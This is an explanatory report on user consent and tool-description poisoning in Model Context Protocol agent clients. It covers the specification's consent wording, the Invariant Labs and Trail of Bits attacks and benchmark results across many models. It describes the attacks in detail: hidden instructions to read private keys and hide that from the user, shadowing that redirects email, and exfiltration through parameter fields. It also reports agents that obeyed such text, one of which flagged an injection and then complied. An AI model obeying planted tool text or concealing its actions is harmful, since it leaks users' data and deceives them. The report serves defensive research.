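# User consent to tools and tool descriptions in AI agent clients

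## How does an agent client learn about a tool, and when can it ask the user?

An AI agent is a language model that can act for a user, for example by searching files, sending messages, running code or booking a room. A language model can only produce text by itself, so an agent acts through tools, which are functions that ordinary software runs when the model requests them. Without tools, as Granados (2026) writes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, the model can only propose steps and "you become its hands". When the model has tools, the user only has to say what they want and sometimes approve what the agent is about to do.

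People use agents through an agent client, such as the desktop assistant Claude Desktop or the coding tool Visual Studio Code. The tools often come from other people through a tool server, which is a program that offers tools to a client and runs on the user's machine or a remote one. Whoever builds the server also writes a description of each tool, which the model reads to work out what the tool does and when to use it. An outside party's words therefore reach the same model that reads the user's requests and acts with the user's access. User consent to tools concerns when the client asks the user about a tool or its description, what the user agrees to by answering, and whether that agreement covers the description.

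Most research on the subject deals with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. It defines the messages that clients use to find and call tools. Its main software development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's announcement of the current revision, dated 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In MCP documents, the agent client is called the "host", and "client" means a connector inside the host that talks to exactly one server. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions.

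### A weather tool from start to finish

The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation explains the message sequence using a harmless tool that looks up the weather. The user first adds the server to the client, which is called registration. If the server is local, the user gives the client a command that starts a program on the user's machine. If it is remote, the user gives the client an address and often signs in.

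The client then asks the server what it offers, by sending a request named `tools/list`. This is discovery. Under the previous revision, of November 2025, the two programs first had to complete an opening handshake. The July revision removed it, so a client can send `tools/list` straight away, or first send an optional `server/discover` request to learn which protocol versions and features the server supports. The server answers with a list of tool definitions. A definition for the weather tool, adapted from the documentation with one annotation added, could look like this:

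```json
{
  "name": "weather_current",
  "title": "Weather",
  "description": "Look up present conditions in a town. Do not use for forecasts.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["location"],
    "properties": {
      "location": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Town name or postcode"
      },
      "units": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["metric", "imperial"],
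        "default": "metric"
      }
    }
  },
  "annotations": { "readOnlyHint": true }
}
```

- `name` identifies the tool, and the client has to repeat it exactly in every call. Names need to be unique only within one server. Two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, in which case the client should tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix.
- `title` is an optional display name for people.
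- `description` is free text on what the tool does and when to use it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) recommends at most 128 characters for a name and gives no limit for a description.
- `inputSchema` lists the parameters in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing data. Here the model must supply a location and may choose the units. Each parameter can carry a description of its own, so the schema is a second place for free text.
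- `annotations` are optional labels by which the server declares how the tool behaves. This one declares that the tool only reads data. It is the server's own statement, and nothing in the message proves it.

A tool's title is the field meant for display, although the specification also calls the description "human-readable". A client can show the user only the title, such as "Weather", and give the model everything else.

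Next the definition enters the model's context, the text the model reads when it produces its next output. The client gathers the definitions from all connected servers into one registry for the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) guide *Client best practices* describes simple clients that put every definition into the context at the start of each conversation, so the model has the server's text before the user types anything. Clients with hundreds or thousands of tools can load definitions only when they are needed. MCP leaves this choice to the client because the protocol covers the exchange of messages and does not govern how an application manages what the model reads, including text from outside servers.

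Suppose the user now asks whether they need a coat in San Francisco. The model produces a structured request that names `weather_current` and gives two arguments, the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". The tool has not run yet, so the client can still show the request to the user, refuse it or pass it on. If the client goes ahead, it invokes the tool by sending the server a `tools/call` message with the name and the arguments. The server looks up the weather and returns a line of text (in the documentation's example, 68°F and partly cloudy), the client adds that line to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

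The server can also change its tools later. In the documentation's example, a client may reuse the tool list for five minutes before it counts as stale. A server can also send a notice when the list has changed, and the client then fetches it again.

### The four points at which a client can ask

A client can ask the user a question at registration, discovery, and invocation, and when a tool later changes. The user could know quite different things at each point.

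When registering a server, the user can know who publishes it, where it runs and, if it is local, what command will start it. The client can't yet show them much about the tools, because it has not fetched the definitions. The official guidance for this stage covers only the server program. For clients that install local servers with one click, the Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* requires a dialog that shows the exact, full command, warns that it will run code on the user's system, and lets the user cancel. This is a sensible defence against a malicious start-up command, but not against a malicious tool description, which arrives later over a connection the user has already approved.

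Some users never see a registration prompt. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a "zero-touch setup" for organisations, in which an administrator authorizes a connector once and employees find it working when they first log in. The administrator has given approval, but an employee whose conversations the agent will read may not know that the server exists.

Discovery is the only point at which a person could read a tool's text before it can have any effect, because the client has the full definitions and can still keep them from the model. A careful user could read every tool, parameter and label the server declares, but would still have to trust that the definitions are accurate. They don't include the code, so a tool described as a weather lookup may do other things as well. Reading one weather tool's definition takes a few seconds, but users are unlikely to read a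 thousand of them. The text is also written for a model, so an ordinary user may not see why a given sentence matters.

The user has the most concrete information at invocation. The client can show which tool the model has chosen and with what arguments, and the user can compare these with what they asked for. A user who saw the full arguments could notice, for example, that the location field of a weather lookup contained a line from a private document. The specification's reason for showing inputs before a call is to prevent such leaks, whether malicious or accidental. But by then the model has already processed the tool definitions, and any influence they have has already shaped the proposed call. Tool poisoning, in which a server's owner places instructions to the model in a tool definition, exploits this. The invocation prompt shows the resulting call but need not show the instruction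 that led to it. If the instruction is in one tool's description and the call goes to another tool, the prompt may not mention the first tool at all.

The July revision also gives servers a simpler way to ask the user questions during a call. Instead of a result, the server returns a message that it needs further input. The client collects the user's answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, the database company Supabase welcomes this as a way to have users confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. This helps when the server is honest, because the server often has better information than the client about which operations are expensive or destructive. It adds no protection against a dishonest server, which controls whether the question is asked and how it is worded.

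Servers can now also supply small graphical interfaces through an extension named MCP Apps. A button in such an interface can start an action without the model proposing it. According to the Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026), these actions follow the same consent path as a direct tool call, so they don't bypass the client's consent prompt, if the client has one.

The user depends most on the client's memory when a tool's definition changes after approval. Unless the client has kept the approved definition and can show what differs, the user can't know that anything is new. Change notices help only in part, because a client receives them only if it subscribes, and the Model Context Protocol documentation warns that some may never arrive. The documentation says that a client receiving a notice refreshes its registry at once and updates what the model can use, but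 it doesn't include a step for asking the user.

### Approval, informed consent and OAuth authorization

Approval is an act that leaves a record, such as a click on "Allow". Informed consent also requires the person to understand what they are allowing and be free to refuse, so an accurate log of approvals may contain no evidence of informed consent.

A user who clicks "Allow" at the weather tool's first call has approved a lookup for San Francisco. If the prompt showed them the location and they understood it, they gave informed consent to that lookup. But if no screen ever displayed the server's description of the tool, it is hard to see how they could have consented to having that description in the model's context. "Always allow" is a standing permission that also covers future calls, whose arguments the user cannot have considered because they do not exist yet.

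OAuth is separate from the other two, but people easily confuse it with them because its screens also have an "Allow" button. It is a widely used standard that lets a person give one application access to their account at another service without sharing the password. Suppose the weather tool could read the user's calendar to find out where the next meeting is. The calendar service would show a page asking whether to grant access and, if the user approved, issue a token, a kind of limited key. The token's scopes state what the holder may do, for example read events but not delete them.

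OAuth determines whose account a client may use and for what, but it doesn't examine the tool's text. For a server that stands between clients and another company's service, the Model Context Protocol security guidance requires the consent page to display the name of the client making the request, the scopes, and the address that will receive the tokens. It doesn't require tool descriptions, so a user can understand the whole page without learning what text the server will send to the model.

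Many servers involve no such page, because authorization is optional in MCP. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) stated this for the November revision, and WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, confirms it for the July one. Servers that communicate over the web should support authorization. Local servers that exchange text directly with the client should not, and instead take any credentials they need from their environment on the user's machine. OAuth can affect which tools the model sees, because a server may limit its list to the tools that the granted scopes permit, but it does not change how those tools are described.

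Even in OAuth, someone the user never approved can exploit a recorded approval, according to the same security guidance. This can happen when a middle server connects clients to another company's service using the same identity for every client. The user approves once, and the service records the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker then registers a new client with the middle server and sends the user a link. When the user follows it, the service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen, and the authorization code goes to the attacker. The guidance's remedy is for the middle server to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check it before forwarding any request. The record must name the client, not merely state that "user has consented". Tool approvals raise the same issue, because a stored approval is of little use unless the client also records what the user approved.

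### What the specification requires and what it recommends

The MCP specification follows a common convention in internet standards, in which MUST marks a requirement and SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for good reason. The Model Context Protocol overview page, in the draft that preceded the July release, adds that these words carry their technical meaning only in capitals. This matters for consent because the strongest sentences on the subject use them in lower case.

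| What the text asks for | Wording | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit user consent before the host invokes any tool | "must", lower case | Overview |
| Users understand what each tool does before authorizing it | "should", lower case | Overview |
| Hosts treat descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | "should", lower case | Overview |
| Clients treat annotations as untrusted, unless the server is trusted | MUST | Tools page |
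| A person can deny tool calls | SHOULD | Tools page |
| The application shows which tools the model has and signals when one runs | SHOULD | Tools page |
| The client asks for confirmation of sensitive operations and shows the inputs before a call | SHOULD | Tools page |
| The client shows the full command and obtains approval before a one-click local installation | MUST | Security guidance |

The Model Context Protocol overview says under "Key Principles" that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". Under the document's own convention, the lower-case "must" makes this a principle without technical force. Capitalized requirement words appear only in the guidelines below, which say that developers SHOULD build robust consent flows. The tools page likewise says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a call. A developer who wants fewer prompts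 can therefore let a client run the weather tool without asking and still claim that it conforms, although this goes against the stated principle and the clear intention of "must" in plain English.

The passages also differ on how often to ask. The overview calls for consent before any tool runs. The tools page recommends confirmation prompts "for operations" in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another, without defining "sensitive". A developer could cite the specification to support a client that asks every time or one that asks only before deletions and payments.

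The only firm rule on untrusted text covers annotations, which are small labels such as `readOnlyHint`. The free-text description has the most room for instructions to the model, but only the lower-case sentence in the overview covers it. Both rules exempt trusted servers, and neither page explains how a server comes to be trusted. A client could reasonably treat the user's approval at registration as the sign of trust. A single click, made before anyone has seen a definition, would then exempt all of that server's later definitions from both rules.

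According to the overview, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". A `tools/call` request carries the tool's name, the arguments, the protocol version and some details about the client, but no field records whether a person approved the call. The server that receives a weather request can't tell whether the user read the prompt or the client never displayed one. The client's developer, or whoever sets conditions for that developer, has to enforce the principles.

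The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists changes to sessions, caching, error codes and sign-in rules in the July 2026 revision, but none to the wording on consent, human review or untrusted descriptions. The protocol's November 2025 tools page already had the same sentences on human review and annotations as the July 2026 revision, and the draft for the next revision keeps them.

The overview in the Model Context Protocol's November *Specification* (2025) had a fourth principle, on sampling, which lets a server ask the client's own model to produce text. Under that principle, users must explicitly approve any such request and should control the prompt and what the server sees of the result. The draft that preceded the July release omits the principle, probably because the July revision deprecates sampling, meaning that new software should not adopt it. Sampling will still work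 for at least twelve months, though, and clients that support it have as much reason to ask the user as before.

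## How can a tool description steer an agent without the user's consent?

Once a client puts a tool's description in the model's context, the text can affect anything the model does next, even if the model never calls that tool. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) read the source code of eleven frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. All eleven passed the description from the server's reply to the model word for word, and none checked it for embedded instructions, web addresses or unusual length.

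The text has its effect while the model plans. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, treats the agent's plan as the output of a function:

`plan = Plan(A, U, {D(T) for every available tool T})`

Here A is the agent, U is the user's request and D(T) is the description of tool T. The braces hold the descriptions of all the tools, so even the description of a tool that never runs is an input to the plan. An attacker adds a passage to an otherwise accurate description, and the attack succeeds if the agent includes the passage in its plan and treats it as necessary for the user's task.

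Shaikh and Montaruli's transcripts fit this account. The passages that worked best in their tests named a legitimate tool and gave a respectable reason for an extra step. The agents seemed to treat that step as a precondition for the job, although the researchers did not examine the models' internals to confirm this. A misled agent therefore looks much like a normal one, because it still does what the user asked while also taking the extra step.

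In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits tested whether a tool could steer an agent without running. It set up a server with a tool that supposedly reported details of the user's computer. The tool's description included a false statement that every command on the computer needed a special prefix. The prefix actually opened the user's home directory to every account on the machine. The description also listed ordinary questions for which the model should add the prefix without calling the tool. The clients and models that Trail of Bits tested, including Claude Desktop, followed these instructions when they used other tools. The company named the attack "line jumping" because it takes effect before the point where a client would ask for approval.

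MCP is also supposed to isolate servers from each other so that a malicious one can't interfere with the rest. Line jumping bypasses this isolation without any connection between the servers, because the same model reads one server's tool descriptions and writes the calls to another.

### Four routes

The simplest way to steer an agent is to put an instruction in the tool description. An attacker could add a sentence to the weather tool's description that requires the agent to open a private file before each lookup. When the user asks about the weather, the agent reads the file and then gives a correct answer.

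Parameter text can draw out data with hardly any instruction, because a model tries to fill in the fields in a schema. In *MCP Prompt Injection* (2025), a researcher at the security company Tenable built a tool with fields for information about the agent's other calls. The model worked out how to fill them and passed along the server's name, the other tool's name and description, and the user's prompt. A weather tool with an extra field for "recent conversation, to improve accuracy" could collect private messages in the same way. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that parameter text takes effect later than the main description, when the model constructs the arguments rather than when it plans.

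A description can also change how the agent uses another tool, which researchers call shadowing. For example, the weather tool's description might contain a supposed rule about how to address emails. If the user then sent an email through a mail server they trust, the agent would still follow the weather server's rule.

Finally, the wording of a description can make a model choose one tool over its rivals. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) took test cases from a standard tool-use benchmark and added a second copy of each tool with an identical interface but an edited description, so any difference in use had to come from the wording. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), summarizing such experiments, reports that two models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, chose the edited tool over ten times as often as the original when its description combined assertive wording, examples of use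 and a claim that the tool was actively maintained.

This last route is harder to condemn than the others because a claim that a tool is well maintained is not an instruction and may be true. But the choice of tool determines which company receives the user's data, and a user who approves the resulting call may never learn that other tools were available. *Advertising to Agents* also cites work in which attractive and formally valid descriptions led models to prefer malicious tools.

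### What Invariant Labs showed in April 2025

The name "tool poisoning attack" comes from *MCP Security Notification*, which the security company Invariant Labs published on 1 April 2025. The notification describes two experiments in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

The first attack used a tool that added two numbers but also had a free-text parameter. The tool's description contained instructions to read a private key for logging in to other machines and a configuration file where Cursor keeps credentials for other servers, then pass the contents of both in the free-text parameter. It also contained instructions for the model not to mention this and to talk about arithmetic instead. The agent read the files and sent their contents to the server.

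Cursor asked for confirmation before the call, but the dialog showed a summarized tool name, and even its expanded view left out part of the input. The key was hidden, so the user approved what looked like an addition. Luca Beurer-Kellner, who co-wrote the disclosure, writes in his own account that Cursor did not display tool descriptions, so the user could see only that a tool existed. The attacker had written the instructions in plain English with no technical disguise, and a person who opened the definition would have spotted them at once.

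The second experiment connected Cursor to a trusted server with an email tool and to a malicious server with another addition tool. The addition tool's description gave a false technical reason for sending all mail to a different address. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the agent used the trusted server's tool to send it to the attacker. The new recipient appeared in the log only in the arguments of that call. Invariant Labs noted that the malicious tool did not have to run, so its name need not appear in the log either. A server could also provide harmless descriptions until the user approved it, then add such text.

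Invariant Labs' two demonstrations in Cursor show that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. In later tests, the success rate depended heavily on the model. Invariant Labs develops security software for agents, so it had a commercial interest in the warning. But Trail of Bits got a similar result in Claude Desktop within the same month, so the problem was not specific to Cursor.

### Separate descriptions for people and models in 2023

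Cursor's users saw a different text from the one the model read. An earlier tool format, ChatGPT plugins, had this split by design. OpenAI announced plugins in 2023 and has since retired them. Each came with a manifest, a small file in which the developer gave the plugin one name and description for people and a separate name and description for the model. In OpenAI's sample, a to-do list manager, the description for people is "Manages your TODOs!" and the one for the model is "An app for managing a user's TODOs".

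Users chose which plugins to enable at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT then added a message with documentation about those plugins to the model's context. OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the developer forum thread *Where is the compact description of your plugin sourced from?*, calls this message "invisible to end users".

The two descriptions in the sample agree, but they were separate free-text fields, so a developer could write quite different things in them. OpenAI knew of the general danger, because its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection", meaning that text from outside could take over the model's behaviour. The manifest did at least make clear which field the model would read. MCP has one description for both the user and the model, but they still see different text whenever a client displays only the title.

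### How instructions in tool results differ

Instructions can also reach a model through a tool's output. For example, a legitimate mail server might deliver a message containing a stranger's commands for the agent. In such cases the attacker is often someone other than the server's owner, and the text arrives only after the agent calls the tool. A poisoned description comes from the server itself and is present from the start of every conversation in which the client loads it.

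One advantage of tool results for an attacker is that they are the newest and most prominent text in the context when the model decides what to do next. *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned descriptions, took attack texts from an existing benchmark for results and moved them into tool descriptions, where they were too weak to be a useful test. A model's resistance to one kind of attack is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to the other.

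A tool's description exists before the tool runs, so a client can at least show it to the user and ask for consent. It can't do this with a malicious result, which does not exist until the tool has run.

### Does the user's approval cover the description's influence?

Users in these cases had approved something. They had added a server, and in Cursor they had also confirmed a call. The argument that this was not consent to what the description did has four premises:

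1. An approval covers what the client put before the user, together with whatever plainly goes with it.
2. The user approved a server at registration, or a particular call at invocation, or both.
3. Neither screen included the description.
4. The description changed the agent's behaviour in a way that does not plainly go with that server or that call.

It follows that neither approval covers the change.

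The first premise is more lenient than the principle in the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification that users "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Some leniency seems right, because a person who adds a weather tool expects the server to give the model instructions for looking up the weather, and would be annoyed to have to approve each sentence of them.

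Adding a server doesn't mean accepting every influence its author has on the agent, although a defender of the status quo could argue that it does, just as installing a program means accepting what the program does. People who install a calculator haven't agreed to let it change where their email is sent. They also have reason to expect that it won't, because MCP is supposed to keep servers separate.

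A client can make the third premise false by showing the user the whole description before the model receives it. If the user reads and understands the description and then accepts it, the argument no longer applies.

The fourth premise depends on what the dialog shows and whether there is a call to approve. If Cursor's dialog had shown the attacker's address in the recipient field, a user who clicked "Allow" would have approved an email to that address, even if carelessly. They still would not have known why the agent proposed it, but it would be odd to say they never approved it. The argument is much stronger when the dialog hides the relevant field, and strongest when the effect involves no call. Trail of Bits suggests, but did not test, that a description could make a model write code with subtle security flaws or leave warnings out of its summaries. The client would then have no call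 to ask about, and the only approval on record would be the one given at registration, before the client had the description.

### An honest description that says "use this tool first"

Honest descriptions also steer agents, and users rarely read those either. If any unread text that affected an agent violated the user's consent, using almost any working tool would involve a violation.

Tenable's logging tool had a harmless purpose, which was to record everything the researcher's agent did. Its description included an instruction to run the tool before any other. Some models always complied, some did so occasionally, and others did so only when he asked about it. He later used the same technique to block a tool he had not approved, with mixed success. He consented to these effects, since he wrote the text and wanted them. But if a stranger put the same logging description into a weather server,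 it would copy the user's prompts to that stranger. The wording would be identical, so it can't show on its own whether the user consented.

Commands are also normal in server text written by honest developers. Anthropic's engineering guidance recommends that developers "prompt-engineer" their tool descriptions, that is, write them to get the behaviour they want from a model. In 2025 MCP servers could also send general instructions alongside individual tool descriptions, and the Model Context Protocol (2025) project's advice on writing them includes the example "Always call 'authenticate' before any 'fetch_*' tools." GitHub (2025) likens these instructions to a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and recommends them for rules such as "always use tool A before tool B". Microsoft (2025) used server instructions to make models follow its recommended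 practices for its Azure cloud service.

Companies that run tool directories restrict what descriptions may say. In its checklist for connectors, its term for listed servers, Anthropic writes, "Describe what the tool does, and don't tell Claude how to behave." The same checklist calls for a statement of when to invoke the tool, which is a direction to the model, so the rule can't be right if taken literally. Anthropic's directory policy is more usefully detailed. In it, Anthropic bars descriptions that make Claude call outside software, or interfere with its use of other tools, "unless requested and intended by a user". It also bars hidden or encoded instructions. In its guidelines for *Plugins*, the current successors to its 2023 plugins, OpenAI forbids text that favours or disparages particular services, text that recommends using a tool more broadly than the user's intent warrants, and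 input fields that collect context "just in case".

These rules suggest that a sentence in a tool description is guidance if it helps the agent use that server's own tools for a task the user has set. It becomes an unauthorized instruction when it adds something the user has not asked for, such as another recipient, more data, an unrelated tool or a new purpose. "Sign in before fetching" is guidance, and so is GitHub's example of a fixed order of tools for reviewing a pull request (a proposed change to code), provided that the user asked for a review. "Run this before every other tool" needs the user's explicit agreement, however good the reason, because it affects work unrelated to its own server.

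If two servers both offer a search tool and one is described as the best choice for recent news, OpenAI's rule on favouritism would leave a reviewer to decide whether that is a helpful fact or an advertisement. The rules also apply only to servers that developers submit to these directories, and a user can add others by hand.

### Why a model cannot simply ignore instructions in descriptions

A blanket rule against obeying tool descriptions would break the tools, because the model needs directions to use them well. The Model Context Protocol documentation calls MCP tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model itself finds them and chooses when to call them. The weather tool's description, for example, includes the sentence "Do not use for forecasts". A model that ignored it would give people today's temperature when they asked about tomorrow's.

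An agent that ignored only the commands in a tool description could still be steered by false statements of fact. Trail of Bits' description relied largely on a false claim about the computer's operating system. A model that treats this claim as true will add the harmful prefix without being told to, because that seems a sensible way to make its commands work.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make this difficulty into a general argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They focus on whether an action is appropriate in its context, and reject both the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data and the hope that a defence could separate the two. In their view, the context includes who is asking, who will receive what, whose data it is, and on what authority. An attacker can lie about any of these in a way that would make the action appropriate if the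 lie were true.

Their proof compares a legitimate request with an attack in which the attacker has produced exactly the same evidence and the agent cannot check the false part. Because the agent observes the same thing in both cases, it must act with the same probability, p, in both. It then carries out the attack with probability p and wrongly refuses the legitimate request with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

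The same argument applies to tool descriptions. Suppose a server's owner writes in a description that company policy requires a copy of every outgoing email to go to an archive address. Some companies do have such a policy, but a model that can't look it up can't tell from the description whether the policy exists or the owner made it up.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian experimented mostly with emails. They had one model write and rewrite emails to an assistant whose user had not authorized it to send anything. At least one version got the assistant to send a message in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails without this rewriting. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which the assistant treated as real permission.

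The "always" in the title is stronger than the theorem. As the paper acknowledges, the proof does not establish that two such indistinguishable situations will always exist. Whether they do depends on what the agent can verify. Nobody seems to have replied directly to the paper yet, but its own results provide part of a reply. In another experiment, a colleague's email combined a permitted task with an unapproved message to an outsider. GPT-5.4 sent the message in 34% of scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had stated that outside messages needed their approval, both rates fell to zero. The rate for GPT-5.2, an older model, fell only from 65% to 12%.

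A defender of strict separation could add that tool descriptions are an easier case than email. An assistant would be useless if it ignored every claim in its user's mail, but it would lose almost nothing by ignoring text about email in a weather server's tool description, since honest reasons for such text are rare. A trade-off remains, but for shadowing it seems to favour refusal.

The ways Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list to resolve the remaining doubt include cryptographic proof of who sent a message, checks against outside records, and asking the user. Asking the user works only if the question includes the disputed claim. An employee who reads that the agent would copy an email to an archive because of company policy may well know that there is no such policy. If the dialog reads only "Allow send_email?", the employee can't tell any better than the model whether the request follows a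 real policy.

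## How often do malicious tool descriptions succeed?

The success rate depends mostly on the model. In the largest test so far, the same attacks worked in 0.4% of runs with one model and almost half with another. Earlier benchmarks reported rates of up to 84%, but they used older models and a looser measure of success. All these rates assume the user has already added a malicious server. Estimates of how many public servers contain poisoned definitions vary even more, from none in a scan of over 14,000 servers to about one in nine.

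### A test of 18 models and 45 attacks

Besides reading the frameworks' source code, Shaikh and Montaruli measured what agents do when one of their servers is malicious. In July 2026, they ran 18 models from nine providers through 45 attack scenarios in each of 12 configurations, for a total of 9,720 combinations. Eleven configurations were frameworks, and the twelfth, a baseline, was the plain OpenAI API, which lets a program call a model without a framework.

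In each run, the agent could use a legitimate server, with five tools for files and web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions. One file in the agent's folder contained a made-up secret. A test program gave the agent a harmless request and recorded what the agent did. Nobody was there to approve or refuse calls, so the results don't show how often a user would have stopped an attack.

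A run counted as a successful attack if either of two automatic checks found something. The first searched every call the agent sent for the attacker's web address, the secret, or an attempt to open the planted file. The second searched the log of the "attacker's" web server, which the researchers ran, for incoming requests. If the model wrote a malicious call but the framework never sent it, the run counted as a failure.

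Attacks succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 runs with a valid outcome, an overall success rate of 22.9%. The other 505 runs ended in errors or involved a model that the framework didn't support. Counting every error as a failed attack would lower the rate to 22.4%, and counting every error as a success would raise it to 24.9%. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated the whole experiment, the overall rate changed by 0.1 percentage points.

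Some of these attacks put the instructions in parameter text, annotations or tool results rather than in the tool's main description. The 26 scenarios that directly poisoned the description succeeded in 27.2% of runs, so that is the better figure for descriptions alone. Both figures are averages over 18 very different models, so the rate for any one user's model may differ.

### Sent calls and confirmed leaks

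Most of the successes rest on the weakest of three kinds of evidence.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The secret reached the attacker's web server | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |
| A request reached that server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The agent sent a malicious call, but nothing reached that server | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |

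In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the last row, the agent put the attacker's web address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. These tools were dummies that recorded the call and returned a canned reply. In another 290 runs, the agent opened the file with the secret but did not send it anywhere. In the remaining 14, it used a tool forbidden in the scenario.

A sent call is good evidence that the agent followed the attacker's instruction, but the call may have contained only an address and no private data. The file reads are weaker evidence because Shaikh and Montaruli did no comparison runs with clean descriptions, so some models might have opened that file anyway while looking around the folder.

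However, the dummies make the attack look less harmful than it could be. A real malicious server receives whatever the agent puts in a call to its tools, as Invariant Labs' addition tool did, without a second web request. The 2.8% is therefore a minimum for leaks under these test conditions, and the 22.9% measures how often agents did something the attacker wanted.

### Why three frameworks stood out

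Nine of the 12 configurations had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the differences among them are small enough to be due to chance. One of the nine was the plain API, at 25.3%, so adding a typical framework gave little or no extra protection.

The other three differed for reasons that had nothing to do with checking descriptions:

- Pydantic AI (16.6%) refuses to register two tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server had copied the name of an honest tool, and 250 runs ended there, before the model had read anything. Without those runs the rate would be 25%, about the same as everyone else's. The rule is a sensible one, but an attacker can get around it by choosing another name.
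- AG2 (4.6%) rarely completed the outgoing call that an attack needed, and no request from it ever reached the attacker's server. The models still wrote the malicious calls. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for safety on this basis, because a different way of connecting its tools would let the calls through.
- smolagents (34.4%) has the model write Python code, in which tools appear as objects with documentation attached. Shaikh and Montaruli think this sidesteps safety training that used ordinary tool definitions. That is plausible, though the experiment didn't isolate it.

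### Differences between models

The gap between models was far larger than the gap between most frameworks.

| Attack success rate | Models |
|---|---|
| Below 2% | Claude Fable 5 (0.4%), Claude Opus 4.8 (1.5%), Claude Sonnet 5 (1.9%) |
| 3% to 5% | DeepSeek-R1 (3.6%), Gemma 3 27B (4.1%) |
| 12% to 15% | GPT-5.5 (12.4%), Claude Haiku 4.5 (12.5%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (14.5%) |
| 21% to 30% | Mistral Large 2 (21.6%), GLM-5 (24.3%), Llama 4 Scout (28.1%), Qwen3-Next-80B (29.8%) |
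| 34% to 50% | Ministral 3 14B (34.3%), GPT-OSS-120B (38.1%), Mistral Large 3 (43.7%), DeepSeek-V3.2 (44.0%), Llama 4 Maverick (44.1%), Amazon Nova Pro (49.7%) |

Anthropic's newer models followed malicious instructions much less often than its older ones, but Mistral Large 3 followed them about twice as often as Mistral Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that these differences depend mainly on how much each company invests in safety training, rather than on a model's size or age. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no data on that investment.

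Some low success rates are stronger evidence than others that a model recognizes these attacks. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description, which is direct evidence that it recognized the attacks. DeepSeek-R1's low rate could also mean that it seldom used its tools properly, since a model that calls no tools can't leak anything through them. Its rate did not vary across the nine similar frameworks, which fits that explanation. A comparison with clean descriptions would have shown whether the explanation is correct.

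The 0.4% rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from two successes in 465 valid runs. In some other runs, the provider's content filter stopped the request before the model produced any output, and these count as errors. Counting all of the model's errors as successful attacks would raise the rate to 13.5%, but a blocked request leaks nothing, so 0.4% seems much closer to the truth.

Claude Sonnet 5 failed in only ten runs, but in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection and then made the malicious call anyway. A user reading the agent's commentary in those runs might have thought the danger had passed.

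Every model also faced the same attacks, which were based on published techniques. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that newer models may have seen similar examples in training. These models' low rates might not hold against new attacks.

### Which attacks worked best

Attacks that targeted the arguments of a call had the highest success rate of any class, 51.9%. Attacks placed in annotations worked in 24.3% of runs, nearly as often as those in descriptions, even though annotations are the one field that the MCP specification requires clients to distrust. Very long definitions that buried the instruction worked in 24.2%. The least successful classes were false claims of authority within the protocol (3.3%) and text hidden in invisible characters, which failed in all 209 runs.

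Most of these classes contain about 210 runs, about what one scenario yields across 12 configurations and 18 models. The 51.9% therefore comes from one attack text tried on many agents, and another text of the same kind could do much better or worse. Wording made a large difference even among the poisoned descriptions. Instructions in a language other than English, presented as a compliance duty, succeeded in 66.0% of runs.

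Some class names are also broader than the scenarios tested. The scenario for "dynamic registration", which had a rate of 3.8%, only mentioned tools being added during a session. No tools were added, so the figure doesn't show how agents respond when a server changes its tools.

### Why earlier benchmarks reported higher rates

*MCPTox*, from August 2025, was the first large benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. It used 353 real tools from 45 public servers and more than 1,300 test cases, in which a poisoned tool was designed to make the agent misuse a legitimate one. Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused openly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did so most often, refused in less than 3% of cases.

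The most successful attacks left the user's task in place and changed one detail, such as the recipient of an email. Their average success rate was 46.7%, compared with 26.7% for attacks that used a supposed background rule to make the agent call a different tool. Attacks that change one detail are hard to catch in an approval prompt, because the altered call looks very much like the one the user wanted.

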